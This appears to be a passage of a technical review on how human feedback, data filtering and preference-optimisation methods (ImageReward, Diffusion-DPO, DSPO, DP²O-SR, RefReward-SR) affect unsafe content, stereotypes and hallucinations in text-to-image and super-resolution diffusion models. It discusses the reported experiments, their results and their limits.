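The word "body" seems to be of the first sort. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts that combined a country's name with the word "body". An automatic nudity detector classified 74% of the 5,000 pictures as unsafe.

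The I2P benchmark tests a wider range of prompts. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) describes it as 4,703 prompts written by real users, in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, shocking, sexual and illegal activity. Kim and colleagues report that a classifier flagged 66% of the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the "shocking" prompts. Some people who wrote those prompts may have wanted a shocking picture, so the benchmark doesn't cleanly separate unwanted content from requested content.

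### Stereotypes in recent models

A 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues used prompts that named an occupation or a trait but no race or gender. According to Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the study found that the resulting images exaggerated existing disparities and that explicitly asking for the opposite of the stereotype had little effect.

Newer models are not reliably fairer. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. A face-analysis program classified each person's apparent gender. One of the researchers checked 50 pictures and agreed with 48 of the classifications. Men made up 77% of the people drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.5, 81% by SDXL and 70% by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In the American workforce figures the researchers used, the average share of men across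 the same occupations is about 50%.

Women make up 48% of scientists in those figures but only 1% to 18% of the scientists in the pictures. The models also drew too many men in jobs that people associate with women. For example, women are 92% of American hair stylists but only 31% of the hair stylists SDXL drew. Exaggerated stereotypes therefore can't fully explain the results, and the models seem to draw men by default.

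Commercial models also default to certain races and genders. Balestri gave Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic" and collected 3,200 pictures. More than 96% of the people appeared white. Gemini's pictures mostly showed women and GPT's mostly showed men, so the gender skew depends on how a company builds its model. Balestri couldn't identify which part of the training is responsible, because neither model is open to inspection.

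Comparing pictures in pairs is a poor way to correct such a skew. A rater who sees two good portraits of male engineers has no reason to object to either, because the skew is visible only across the whole collection. Feedback could help if raters judged sets of pictures, or if developers set a target for the proportions.

### Changing only the training data

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested how unsafe training data affects a text-to-image model. They trained the same model several times on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, without anyone rating its outputs. Each version then generated 10,000 images from prompts, nine tenths of which were meant to elicit unsafe content. A classifier judged which images were unsafe in categories such as nudity, violence, hate and self-harm.

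| Training data and other changes | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe images | 26.4% |
| 5% unsafe images | 25.5% |
| 1.2% unsafe images (the unfiltered dataset) | 20.6% |
| No images that the classifier flagged | 16.6% |
| No images that any of four classifiers flagged | 13.6% |
| Real web photographs, none flagged by the classifier | 23.1% |
| No flagged images, and a safety-trained text encoder | 9.6% |
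| No flagged images, then fine-tuning on about 3,000 attractive, safe pictures | 25.3% |

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe outputs, with most of the increase at low levels of contamination. The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, the rate of unsafe outputs was 20.6% for a dataset of 7.9 million images and 26.2% for a dataset of one million. Nudity and sexual content rose most consistently with contamination, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship to it.

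Friedrich and colleagues describe the rise from 1.2% unsafe inputs to 20.6% unsafe outputs as a 17-fold amplification. That increase mostly reflects the choice of prompts, because 1,000 harmless prompts produced unsafe images only about 1% of the time, regardless of the model's training data. But a sample of that size may not include many harmless wordings that produce unsafe images, such as the country names followed by "body".

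Strict filtering did not eliminate unsafe pictures. The researchers suggest that a model can combine elements from safe images into an unsafe one. For example, it might learn about knives from cooking photographs and frightened faces from film stills. The rate of unsafe pictures fell further when the researchers replaced the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe concepts.

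The share of unsafe pictures ranged from 9.6% to 26.4% among models trained without human feedback, so the lack of feedback can't explain the differences between them. Feedback might still reduce the unsafe pictures that remain after filtering, but the experiment did not test reinforcement learning.

Training on attractive pictures also made the model less safe, even though four classifiers had found nothing unsafe in the pictures. The researchers suspect that the model became more capable and its images more realistic, which made it better at drawing whatever the prompt described.

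They also scored the outputs with ImageReward, a network that predicts human preferences. The people who rated images for it had also assessed harmlessness. On the mostly adversarial prompts, the average score was −1.01 for the model trained without flagged images and −0.99 for the one trained on the most unsafe images. A general preference score can therefore miss a large difference in safety. One likely reason is that such scores are also higher when a picture matches its prompt, and these prompts were requests for unsafe content.

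### Removing nudity with human feedback

Kim and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether missing feedback causes unsafe pictures. Many methods can make a model avoid a concept that the developer names, such as "nudity". The researchers argue that one word captures people's judgement poorly, for instance about a nude in a classical painting. Their method, Human Feedback Inversion, replaces the word with something learned from people's ratings.

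Stable Diffusion generated pictures from prompts about nudity, and five people judged which ones contained it, giving 650 answers in less than three hours. A reward model learned to predict these answers and selected the 50 pictures it scored highest. Software then searched for a token, an artificial word represented by a list of numbers, that would make Stable Diffusion draw similar pictures. Existing methods for removing concepts could use this token in place of the word "nudity".

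The researchers also developed their own removal method, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD), which minimises

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t;v^*)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is a noisy image, $v^*$ is the token, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise. Training uses the second estimate, which is made without text, as a fixed target. The model therefore learns to treat the token like an empty prompt. Unlike the ordinary denoising loss, this loss is designed to remove a specific harm.

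The table gives the share of unsafe pictures for the prompts with country names, according to the nudity detector:

| Removal method | With the word "nudity" | With the token from human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | – |
| Negative prompt | 30.7% | 5.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 58.1% | 43.0% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 32.3% | 14.8% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 51.5% | 61.3% |
| SDD | 2.8% | 0.3% |

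The token helped most methods, some greatly, but made Forget-Me-Not worse. However, these comparisons change two things at once, because the token comes from both pictures and ratings. When the researchers learned the token from randomly chosen pictures, without the ratings, the unsafe rate rose by only 1.74 percentage points.

If that experiment used SDD, the rate without ratings was about 2.0%, and removing nudity without ratings would account for about 72 of the 74 percentage points by which the method lowered the rate. The remaining difference could still matter to a popular service, since 2.0% is about seven times as many unsafe pictures as 0.3%.

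The detector's results also depend on what it counts. With the token, six of the nine removal settings produced more pictures with exposed body parts, although most produced fewer pictures that the detector classified as unsafe overall.

Feedback may be more useful for harms that are harder to name. For bloody images, the researchers asked people to rank pictures instead of answering yes or no. With the resulting token, the share of SDD's pictures that were flagged fell from 30.8% to 23.4% on I2P's "shocking" prompts. The researchers did not report this test without human feedback, so it isn't clear how much the rankings contributed.

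### Degrading associations

Some pictures are offensive because of how they combine two harmless subjects. In *T-HITL Effectively Addresses Problematic Associations in Image Generation*, Epstein, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a research version of Meta's Emu model that, when prompted for a woman with a hippopotamus, generated a hippopotamus with human features. Blocking either word would also block many innocent requests.

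The Meta researchers used a language model to write prompts that described the person and the animal or object separately, with distinct clothing, colours and activities. Emu made 10 to 15 pictures for each prompt. Annotators removed pictures that merged the two subjects or left one out, and in a further round they kept only those that looked good enough. Several people reviewed each picture, and the majority view decided whether it stayed. The researchers then shortened the prompts and fine-tuned the image model on the remaining pictures.

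The share of faulty pictures fell from 25% to 0% for the hippopotamus prompt, from 50% to 0% for a wheelchair user with a vegetable, and from 100% to 0% for an aromantic person (someone who feels little or no romantic attraction) with a sheep. The paper doesn't report how many pictures these percentages are based on. If there were four pictures per prompt, the fall from 25% to 0% would be a difference of one picture.

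There was also no comparison with a model fine-tuned on unscreened pictures. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the problem arises partly because the model doesn't follow prompts closely enough. If so, training on more pictures of people beside animals might have helped even without annotators, although most of the unscreened examples would have been flawed, since very few of the sheep pictures passed both rounds.

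### Unrequested sexual content

Stable Diffusion 1.4 sometimes drew nude female torsos when the prompt was "A statue of a mermaid". Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, tried to correct such pictures without changing the rest of the image. Their method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(\hat I)-\beta\,\lVert(1-M)\odot(\hat I_0-\hat I)\rVert\,\big]$$

The original model's picture is $\hat I_0$, and $\hat I$ is the new model's picture from the same prompt and starting noise. The reward $r$ is higher when a classifier detects less explicit content. The mask $M$ is 1 where the original picture has a problem and 0 elsewhere, so the second term penalises changes outside the problem area. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

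For 100 prompts that had led to over-sexualised pictures, 11 people per prompt compared each method's output with the original:

| Method | Less sexualised | More sexualised | More artifacts or a worse match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 63% | 8% | 41% |
| DRaFT (the same reward, without the mask) | 59% | 11% | 52% |
| Focus-N-Fix | 69% | 1% | 26% |

Focus-N-Fix did best on all three measures, but its reward came from a classifier, and the 11 raters saw only the finished results. Safe Latent Diffusion, which uses no ratings and steers the model away from unsafe concepts as it generates a picture, reduced sexual content almost as much. The choice of prompts may have made every method look more effective than it was, because the original pictures were known to be bad and generating another one might have helped even without the method.

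The reward also has to target the specific harm. *A Benchmark for Text-to-Image Alignment and Kernelized Direct Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Borah and colleagues, 2025) introduces about 100,000 preference pairs about hateful images. Each pair contains a hateful and a non-hateful picture for the same prompt, and the prompts come from real hate speech about race, gender or disability. AI models labelled most of the pictures, and people checked the labels. General preference data instead records which picture looks better, and some reward models trained on it make pictures more sexualised.

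These experiments support a narrower claim than Cai and colleagues make. Ordinary training does nothing specific to prevent harmful images, and adding a target for a particular harm can reduce the images that contain it. People's ratings can define that target more precisely, but using a word or a classifier instead often achieves most of the reduction.

All of these experiments used text-to-image models, and none measured how often a restoration model trained on pairs produces sexual, violent or hateful content. Restoration models such as SUPIR and SeeSR contain text-to-image models, so they could in principle produce such content too, especially when the input photograph is badly blurred.

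### Filtering the data or the output

Filtering unsafe images out of the training data changes what the model itself learns. In the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, filtering lowered the unsafe rate on adversarial prompts from 28.2%, for the model trained on 5% unsafe images, to 18.3%, with no measurable effect on image quality. However, later fine-tuning can undo much of this benefit, and applying the filter to a finished model's data requires retraining the model.

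An output filter checks each picture after the model makes it. Developers can add or update a filter without retraining the model, but it protects people only where the operator runs it. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that existing moderation tools had high precision but low recall, meaning that most of the pictures they flagged were harmful, but they missed many other harmful pictures.

Filtering the training data or the output does not work well for stereotypes, because a photograph of a male engineer is unobjectionable to a filter that examines one picture at a time. Developers could instead change the proportions in the training data, such as the share of engineers who are men. The moderation tools also performed poorly on hate speech, which often depends on context.

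### Pictures that users ask for

Harmful images that users ask for are a different problem, because the model is doing what the user wants. Giakoumoglou and colleagues gave five open models prompts that asked for harmful content and had people judge 1,500 of the images. The models produced harmful content for 89.2% of the prompts about gore, 47.6% of the sexual prompts, 46.0% for hate speech, 43.6% for stereotypes and 34.5% for self-harm. Some of the models were versions that users had fine-tuned on explicit material, so these averages don't apply to any one developer's product.

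Newer models may comply more often. Friedrich and colleagues ran their mostly adversarial prompts on 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and the unsafe rate rose by about six percentage points per year. Hate and self-harm rose fastest, while nudity stayed roughly flat, possibly because developers filter sexual content more carefully than other kinds. Greater realism could also raise the measured rates. The study's first author works at Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image models.

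From late 2025, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. The images gave the users what they wanted but harmed the people shown in them. Training on those users' feedback would have made the problem worse, since they would presumably have rated convincing images highly.

Independent raters could reject such pictures, but they can't always tell which ones are harmful. An intimate picture of someone who agreed to it may look exactly like one of someone who didn't, and neither raters nor classifiers can reliably determine from the pixels whether the person exists and consented. A service can still refuse to sexualise any photograph that a user uploads.

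The law can restrict such images even if users want them. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The unsafe rates reported by Friedrich and colleagues don't measure how many images would break such a law, because their classifiers use broader categories and the researchers excluded illegal material from their tests.

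## Training on human preferences

Preference training turns a record of which pictures people chose into a loss. Developers can train a reward model to predict the choices and then tune the image model to produce images that the reward model scores highly, or tune the image model on the choices directly. Text-to-image researchers used both methods before Cai and colleagues adapted the direct one to super-resolution.

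### Reward models

A reward model gives each picture $x$ a score $r(x)$. Its training relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which Molodetskikh and colleagues used to turn votes into scores. A shorter, equivalent form is

$$P(x_w \text{ beats } x_l)=\sigma\big(r(x_w)-r(x_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A reward model calculates the score from the picture, so it can also score pictures that nobody has judged. Its training loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(r(x_w)-r(x_l))$, where $x_w$ is the picture people chose and $x_l$ is the other one. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the chosen picture scores 1 higher, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

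In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained an early reward model of this kind for text-to-image generation. They collected prompts from real users, with four to nine generated pictures for each. Annotators from a data-labelling company rated each picture for alignment (whether it matched the prompt), fidelity (whether the things in it had believable forms) and harmlessness, then ranked the pictures for each prompt from best to worst. After two months the researchers had rankings for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs.

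The loss uses only the rankings, so a harmlessness rating matters only if it changed a picture's rank. The loss also compares only pictures made for the same prompt. If all nine pictures for a prompt are degrading, the network learns which one people disliked least, but not that all nine are unacceptable.

Two annotators ranked about 65% of pairs the same way, and the finished network matched people's choices in 65% of the test pairs. CLIP's measure of how well a picture fits its prompt matched 55%, and random guessing would match 50%. Averages were far more reliable than single comparisons. When Xu, Liu and colleagues averaged the network's scores over 1,000 pictures per model, the averages ranked six text-to-image models in the same order as the researchers did by eye.

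They then used the network to tune Stable Diffusion. When the model removed noise in 40 steps, good and bad pictures had clearly different scores after about 30. Their method therefore stops at a random later step, predicts the finished picture directly, and adjusts the image model's parameters to raise the picture's score. It also keeps the ordinary denoising loss to stop the model from overfitting to the network's scores. The image model learns about people's choices only through the network's imitation of them, so any mistake in the imitation becomes part of the training goal.

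### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, needs no separate reward network. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2023. Suppose that tuning maximises a reward $r$ minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model. Let $c$ be the input, such as a prompt or a damaged photograph, and let $p_0(x\mid c)$ be the probability that the starting model produces picture $x$. The best possible tuned model is then

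$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_0(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_0(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

Both pictures in a pair come from the same input, so the last term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is how much more probable each picture has become since tuning began. The loss for a pair is therefore

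$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{p_0(x_w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{p_0(x_l\mid c)}\right)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model during tuning.

A diffusion model reaches a picture through many steps, which makes the probability of the finished picture impractical to calculate. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, works with the separate steps instead. At each step the model's prediction is the centre of a bell curve, and the logarithm of a bell curve falls in proportion to the squared distance from its centre. The log-ratio for a step is therefore roughly proportional to a difference between two squared errors:

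$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_0}\;\propto\;-\big[e_\theta(x)-e_0(x)\big],\qquad e_\theta(x)=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is picture $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ added, and $e_\theta(x)$ and $e_0(x)$ are the tuned and starting models' errors in estimating that noise. Substituting these errors into the loss gives

$$L=-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(e_\theta(x_w)-e_0(x_w))-(e_\theta(x_l)-e_0(x_l))\big]\Big)$$

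Each calculation uses one random step to represent all $T$ steps, which adds a factor of $T$. In this formula, $\beta$ includes that factor and the other constants.

Cai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 8,000. With that value, tiny changes in error have a large effect:

| | Winner's error, compared with the starting model | Loser's error, compared with the starting model | Value inside $\sigma$ | Loss |
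|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Winner improves | 0.0002 lower | 0.0001 higher | 2.4 | 0.087 |
| Winner deteriorates | 0.0001 higher | 0.0004 higher | 2.4 | 0.087 |

In the second row, the model has become better at reproducing the picture people chose. In the third row, it has become worse at this, but the loss is the same because its reproduction of the rejected picture has worsened even more. DPO therefore rewards a wider gap between how well the model reproduces the two pictures, which does not guarantee that the preferred one becomes more likely.

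It may be easier to widen the gap by raising the error on the loser than by lowering the error on the winner, since an error can rise without limit but can't fall below zero. In super-resolution, the two pictures are also versions of the same photograph, so a change that spoils one will probably affect the other. The loss limits this damage because each pair's influence on the model is proportional to 1 minus $\sigma$, which falls from 0.5 before tuning to 0.08 once the value inside $\sigma$ reaches 2.4.

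### How DSPO applies preferences to separate objects

Because a restoration can win on overall appearance despite a local hallucination, Cai and colleagues designed DSPO (Direct Semantic Preference Optimization) to collect a verdict on each object instead of the whole picture:

1. A model already trained on pairs restores each low-quality image four times with different settings, such as stronger or weaker guidance.
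2. Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, divides the results into regions.
3. Annotators compare the four versions of each object and choose the best and the worst.
4. The picture with the best version becomes the winner for that object and the picture with the worst version becomes the loser. The loss counts denoising errors only inside the object's outline.

The same restoration can thus be the winner for a face and the loser for the tree behind it. If $s_m$ is the outline of object $m$, and $e(x,s_m)$ is the denoising error inside it, the loss is

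$$L=-\sum_m w_m\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(e_\theta(x_w,s_m)-e_0(x_w,s_m))-(e_\theta(x_l,s_m)-e_0(x_l,s_m))\big]\Big)$$

The weight $w_m$ is the object's share of the total area of all the objects.

Taken literally, this formula favours large objects twice. Suppose a tree covers 40% of the area and a face covers 2%. The squared error already adds up 20 times as many pixels for the tree, and the weight multiplies the result by another 20. At the start of tuning, the same improvement at every pixel therefore counts 400 times as much for the tree as for the face. An ordinary pixel loss would count it 20 times as much. (If the code averages the error within each outline instead of adding it up, the ratio for DSPO is also 20.)

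The annotation is also biased towards large objects. Ten image-processing specialists judged only the five largest regions in each of the first 500 images of the training dataset, or 2,500 regions in all. They would rarely have judged small lettering or distant faces, where a wrong detail could matter most.

DSPO also collects feedback in words. BLIP, a captioning model, describes each restored object, and annotators select the wrong descriptions. If the restoration model has turned a stone into a bird, the rejected description "a bird" becomes a negative prompt, and guidance steers the restoration away from it. SUPIR uses words such as "blur" in a similar way, but DSPO's words come from errors that people found.

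The article defines a wrong description in two ways. In one passage, a description is wrong if the restored object it describes contradicts the low-quality input. In another, it is wrong if it doesn't match the restored object, but this test would catch BLIP's captioning mistakes instead of the restoration model's hallucinations. It is also unclear which negative prompt a new photograph would receive, since nobody would have checked its descriptions.

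### What people thought of DSPO

Cai and colleagues asked annotators, who could see the low-quality input, to compare the one-step model's outputs before and after preference tuning. Over three rounds of annotation, the tuned model won an average of 73.6% of comparisons on DRealSR and 75.6% on RealSR. Annotators also preferred it to Diffusion-DPO, which used whole pictures, and to a model fine-tuned only on the preferred pictures. The last result suggests that training on the rejected pictures helped, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments with damaged hands.

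These win rates are good evidence that training on preferences produces restorations people prefer, but weaker evidence that it reduces artifacts and hallucinations, because a vote does not record whether the losing picture was blurred, badly coloured or factually wrong. The article shows examples with fewer false details but doesn't count them. It also doesn't make clear whether the judges were the same ten people whose choices trained the model. If they were, the win rates partly measure how well the model learned those ten people's taste.

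A second version of DSPO uses eight automatic scores instead of annotators. It rescales the scores so that higher is always better, adds them up, and treats the totals as preferences. Four of the scores compare the restored image with its reference image. This version also rejects a description if it differs too much from BLIP's description of the same object in the reference image.

On DRealSR, this version raised MUSIQ from 64.7 to 65.8 and left PSNR almost unchanged, at 27.97 dB compared with 27.92 dB. The step with rejected descriptions accounted for 0.7 points of the MUSIQ gain, but MUSIQ can't show whether that step removed any hallucinations. All the results for the multi-step model come from this version. Nobody compared the two versions' outputs side by side, so it is unknown how much the ten annotators added beyond what the scores could have supplied.

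### Other sources of preference

Later methods differ mainly in how they decide which output is better. *DP²O-SR* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ranks outputs by automatic scores, and *Enhancing Diffusion-based Restoration Models via Difficulty-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with IQA Reward* (Xu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) uses one such score as a reward. *Perceptual Quality Optimization of Image Super-Resolution* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network called Efficient-PBAN on people's ratings of restored images, while Song and colleagues train their network, RefReward-SR, on people's rankings. *Hallucination Score* describes a method that compares outputs with their originals.

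| Method | Training signal | What people saw when they supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| DSPO, first version | Ten people's choices | Four versions of an object, with captions |
| DSPO, second version | Eight automatic scores | No new judgements |
| DP²O-SR | Nine scores that imitate people's judgements | No new judgements |
| Xu, Chu and colleagues | One score that imitates people's ratings | No new judgements, except in one variant |
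| Efficient-PBAN | A model of 23 people's ratings, plus SSIM | One restored image at a time |
| RefReward-SR | A model of people's rankings, plus two automatic scores | The low-resolution input and four candidates |
| *Hallucination Score* | Similarity to the original, plus MUSIQ | No new judgements |

### Automatic scores in place of people

DP²O-SR takes advantage of the randomness of diffusion models. Wu and colleagues restored each of 30,000 photographs up to 64 times, changing only the starting noise. Three of their nine scores compare a restoration with the original and six judge it alone. They combined both kinds because the first kind alone led to overly smooth pictures and the second alone encouraged hallucination. The reward for a restoration is

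$$R=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{\text{3 with original}}\bar s\Big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{6 without}}\bar s\Big),\qquad \bar s=\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

Here $s$ is the raw score, reversed for metrics where lower is better, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the worst and best scores among the restorations of the same photograph. This rescaling can exaggerate small differences. If the MUSIQ scores for one photograph range only from 70.0 to 70.4, a restoration at 70.4 gets 1 and one at 70.0 gets 0, although viewers might see no difference.

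The best few restorations then become winners and the worst few become losers, and every winner is paired with every loser. For a 0.8-billion-parameter model based on Stable Diffusion 2, the researchers took the top 8 and bottom 8 of 32 restorations, which gives 64 pairs per photograph. For a 12-billion-parameter model based on FLUX, they took the top 4 and bottom 4 of 64, which gives 16 pairs. The smaller model's reward could collapse with too few winners and losers, while the larger model learned better from a few extreme examples. The researchers trained with the Diffusion-DPO loss, set $\beta$ to 5,000, and gave more weight to pairs with a large gap in reward.

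Ten people then chose the best high-quality version of each low-quality image. They preferred the tuned model to the untuned one in 67.5% of choices for the smaller model and 69.5% for the larger. These figures are not far below DSPO's win rates, although the studies used different models, photographs and participants. The nine scores reflect some human judgement because their developers trained them on people's opinions of other images. But the tuning used no human judgements of the model's own outputs, so a model can move towards people's preferences without new human feedback.

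Tuning also corrected some false details. In one example the researchers chose, the untuned larger model drew nines on two dice that showed sixes, and the tuned model drew sixes from the same starting noise. They don't report how often such corrections occurred. Part of the benefit may be consistency. The spread of MUSIQ scores across ten restorations of the same photograph fell by more than half for both models, and the worst restorations improved the most, so a user who runs the program once is less likely to get a poor result.

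Xu, Chu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on dark, rainy and blurred photographs. The model restores an image, DeQA-Score rates the result, and training makes the choices that led to above-average ratings more probable. The method applies this reward mainly to restorations that are far from the original. As a restoration gets closer, the ordinary denoising loss takes over:

$$L=\sum_i (1-w_i)\,L_{\text{denoise},i}+\sum_i w_i\,L_{\text{reward},i},\qquad w_i=\frac{\lVert y_i-g_i\rVert}{\max_j\lVert y_j-g_j\rVert}$$

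In this formula, $y_i$ is a restoration in the current batch and $g_i$ its original. The worst restoration in each batch has a weight of 1, so it learns from the reward alone. (The full method also has an optional penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.)

The researchers compared several ways of continuing to train DiffBIR, a diffusion model, on a standard set of dark photographs. Its PSNR was 16.9 dB at first. Extra training with the ordinary loss, focused on difficult images, raised it to 17.4 dB. Reinforcement learning raised it to 18.5 dB when the reward was closeness to the original and to 22.1 dB when the reward was DeQA-Score. The larger gain is surprising because DeQA-Score is computed without the original, while PSNR measures closeness to it. DiffBIR may have gained so much because a dark photograph restored with the wrong overall brightness has a very large squared error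 and also looks bad, so correcting the brightness would improve both PSNR and DeQA-Score. For seven other models, training with DeQA-Score beat extra ordinary training by only 0.6 to 1.0 dB.

In one variant, people helped label the tuned model's outputs, and the researchers used these labels to update the quality score. A second round of reinforcement learning then raised DiffBIR's PSNR to 23.4 dB. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the labels and how much from the extra round. PSNR also measures how close an output is to the original image, not whether people prefer it.

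### Reward models trained on restorations

General quality scores are trained mostly on older kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, so Zhou and colleagues had 23 people rate 720 outputs from 15 super-resolution methods. Raters saw each image alone, so they could not tell whether its details were correct. The researchers trained Efficient-PBAN to predict these ratings from the output and the original together, then added it to the training loss for two existing models, CAMixerSR and LINF.

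People rated the results on a scale of up to 5:

| Loss added in further training | CAMixerSR | LINF |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.83 | 2.42 |
| SSIM | 2.92 | 2.50 |
| Efficient-PBAN | 3.00 | 1.92 |
| SSIM and Efficient-PBAN | 3.25 | 2.75 |

This is one of the cleaner tests of what human ratings add, because one row of the results uses the same extra loss without them. Efficient-PBAN, a network trained on people's opinions, helped only when combined with SSIM, which compares the output with the original image. Adding it to SSIM raised the average rating by 0.33 points for CAMixerSR and 0.25 for LINF, but using it alone made LINF clearly worse. The researchers report that without SSIM to keep the whole image consistent, visible borders appeared between the small windows in which the models process an image.

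Song and colleagues addressed the main weakness of rating images alone by also showing annotators the low-resolution input. For each input in their dataset, RefSR-18K, annotators ranked four candidates, drawn from the outputs of eight models and the original photograph, by how consistent they were with the input and how plausible they looked. The written guidelines explicitly mention hallucinations, such as a blurred tiger that becomes a cat or a brick wall that becomes smooth concrete. Annotators decided for themselves how to weigh a realistic but altered scene against a faithful one with artifacts.

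At least three people judged each group. The researchers tested candidate annotators against experts, accepted only about half of them, and discarded groups on which people disagreed substantially. This left 4,699 groups with 18,796 images in total. Discarding groups makes the dataset more consistent, but it also removes the cases where there is no shared preference to learn.

The rankings show that the original photograph is a better training target than some criticism of pair-based training implies. People preferred restorations by LucidFlux and HYPIR, two of the strongest recent models, to the original only 14.2% and 12.8% of the time, so a model that reproduced the original exactly would have done very well in this study.

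RefReward-SR is Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model for images and text, tuned on these rankings. It receives the input and one candidate, writes a short explanation and gives a score. During tuning it scores each candidate several times, and the researchers convert the scores into a probability $\hat p$ that one candidate beats another. The reward for each comparison is

$$\sqrt{p\,\hat p}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-\hat p)}$$

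where $p$ is 1 if people preferred the first candidate, 0 if they preferred the second and 0.5 for a tie. If people preferred the first and $\hat p$ is 0.81, the reward is 0.9. If $\hat p$ is 0.25, the reward is 0.5.

Its rankings agreed with people's on 85.0% of pairs, about as often as annotators agreed with each other (84.7%). When half of the candidates came from two unfamiliar models or other new combinations, agreement was 80.2%, compared with 81.8% among annotators. LPIPS agreed with people on 62.5% and 58.8% of pairs in the two tests, respectively. Part of the advantage over LPIPS comes from also scoring up to four enlarged crops of each picture. But the method ignores any crop that covers less than 10% of the picture, so it never scores a small sign or a distant face separately. DSPO's annotation had a similar limitation.

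The researchers then tuned the FLUX-based model from DP²O-SR with reinforcement learning. For each input, the model produced several restorations and learned to favour those with a higher reward than the rest. The reward combined RefReward-SR with two other metrics, LPIPS to keep the output close to the original and DeQA-Score to keep it sharp.

Fifteen volunteers with experience in image processing compared the results on 20 photographs, again with the low-resolution input in view. The newly tuned model won 72.7% of its comparisons, the DP²O-SR version 67.1% and the untuned model 60.2%. These figures are averages over all opponents, including two weaker models, so they don't show how often one version beat another directly. The new model's lead of 5.6 percentage points over the DP²O-SR version, on only 20 photographs, is modest evidence that people's rankings of restorations are better for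 tuning than general quality scores.

Song and colleagues also tuned the model without RefReward-SR, keeping the other two rewards. This version scored higher on MUSIQ (73.5, compared with 71.7 for the full method), but its example pictures showed more distorted structures. Volunteers did not compare the two versions, though doing so would have isolated the effect of the human rankings more directly.

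### Tuning against hallucination without raters

The method in *Hallucination Score* uses the original, but no new human judgements. Its researchers wanted to reduce the false details that GPT-4o had found, but running GPT-4o on every training image would be expensive, and its written answers do not show how a small change to the picture would alter the score. They therefore looked for a substitute that a computer could optimise directly. Features from DINO, a network that learned to recognise image content without human labels, tracked GPT-4o's scores better than most ordinary metrics did. The reward is

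$$r=\cos\big(g(\hat x),g(x)\big)+\lambda\cos\big(q(\hat x),q(x)\big)$$

where $g$ extracts DINO features from the output $\hat x$ and the original $x$, and $q$ is MUSIQ. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction. Training passes the reward back through the noise-removal steps and changes only a small set of added parameters. It took 200 rounds with 32 images in each.

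With $\lambda$ set to 0.05, the average hallucination score, where 5 means no hallucination, rose from 2.99 to 3.85 for SeeSR and from 2.54 to 3.74 for PASD. SeeSR's restorations did not become blurrier by the usual measures. MUSIQ rose from 68.7 to 70.3 and LPIPS improved from 0.319 to 0.255, though PSNR fell by 0.7 dB. On real photographs from RealSR, SeeSR's hallucination score rose from 2.92 to 3.69. In one example, the untuned model covered a bare hand with clothing, and the tuned model restored the skin.

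MUSIQ imitates people's ratings, so this reward partly depends on human judgement. But the reward reduced hallucination even without MUSIQ. With DINO features alone, SeeSR's score was 3.91, slightly better than with MUSIQ included, though the pictures were less sharp.

The results depended heavily on the choice of features. Using only DINO's last layer raised the hallucination score further, to 4.25, but lowered MUSIQ to 31.7, close to that of a blurred enlargement. Using squared error as the reward gave a hallucination score of 3.65 and a MUSIQ of 44.0. Combining several layers of DINO features penalised changes in content without requiring every pixel to match, which let the model keep its sharp texture.

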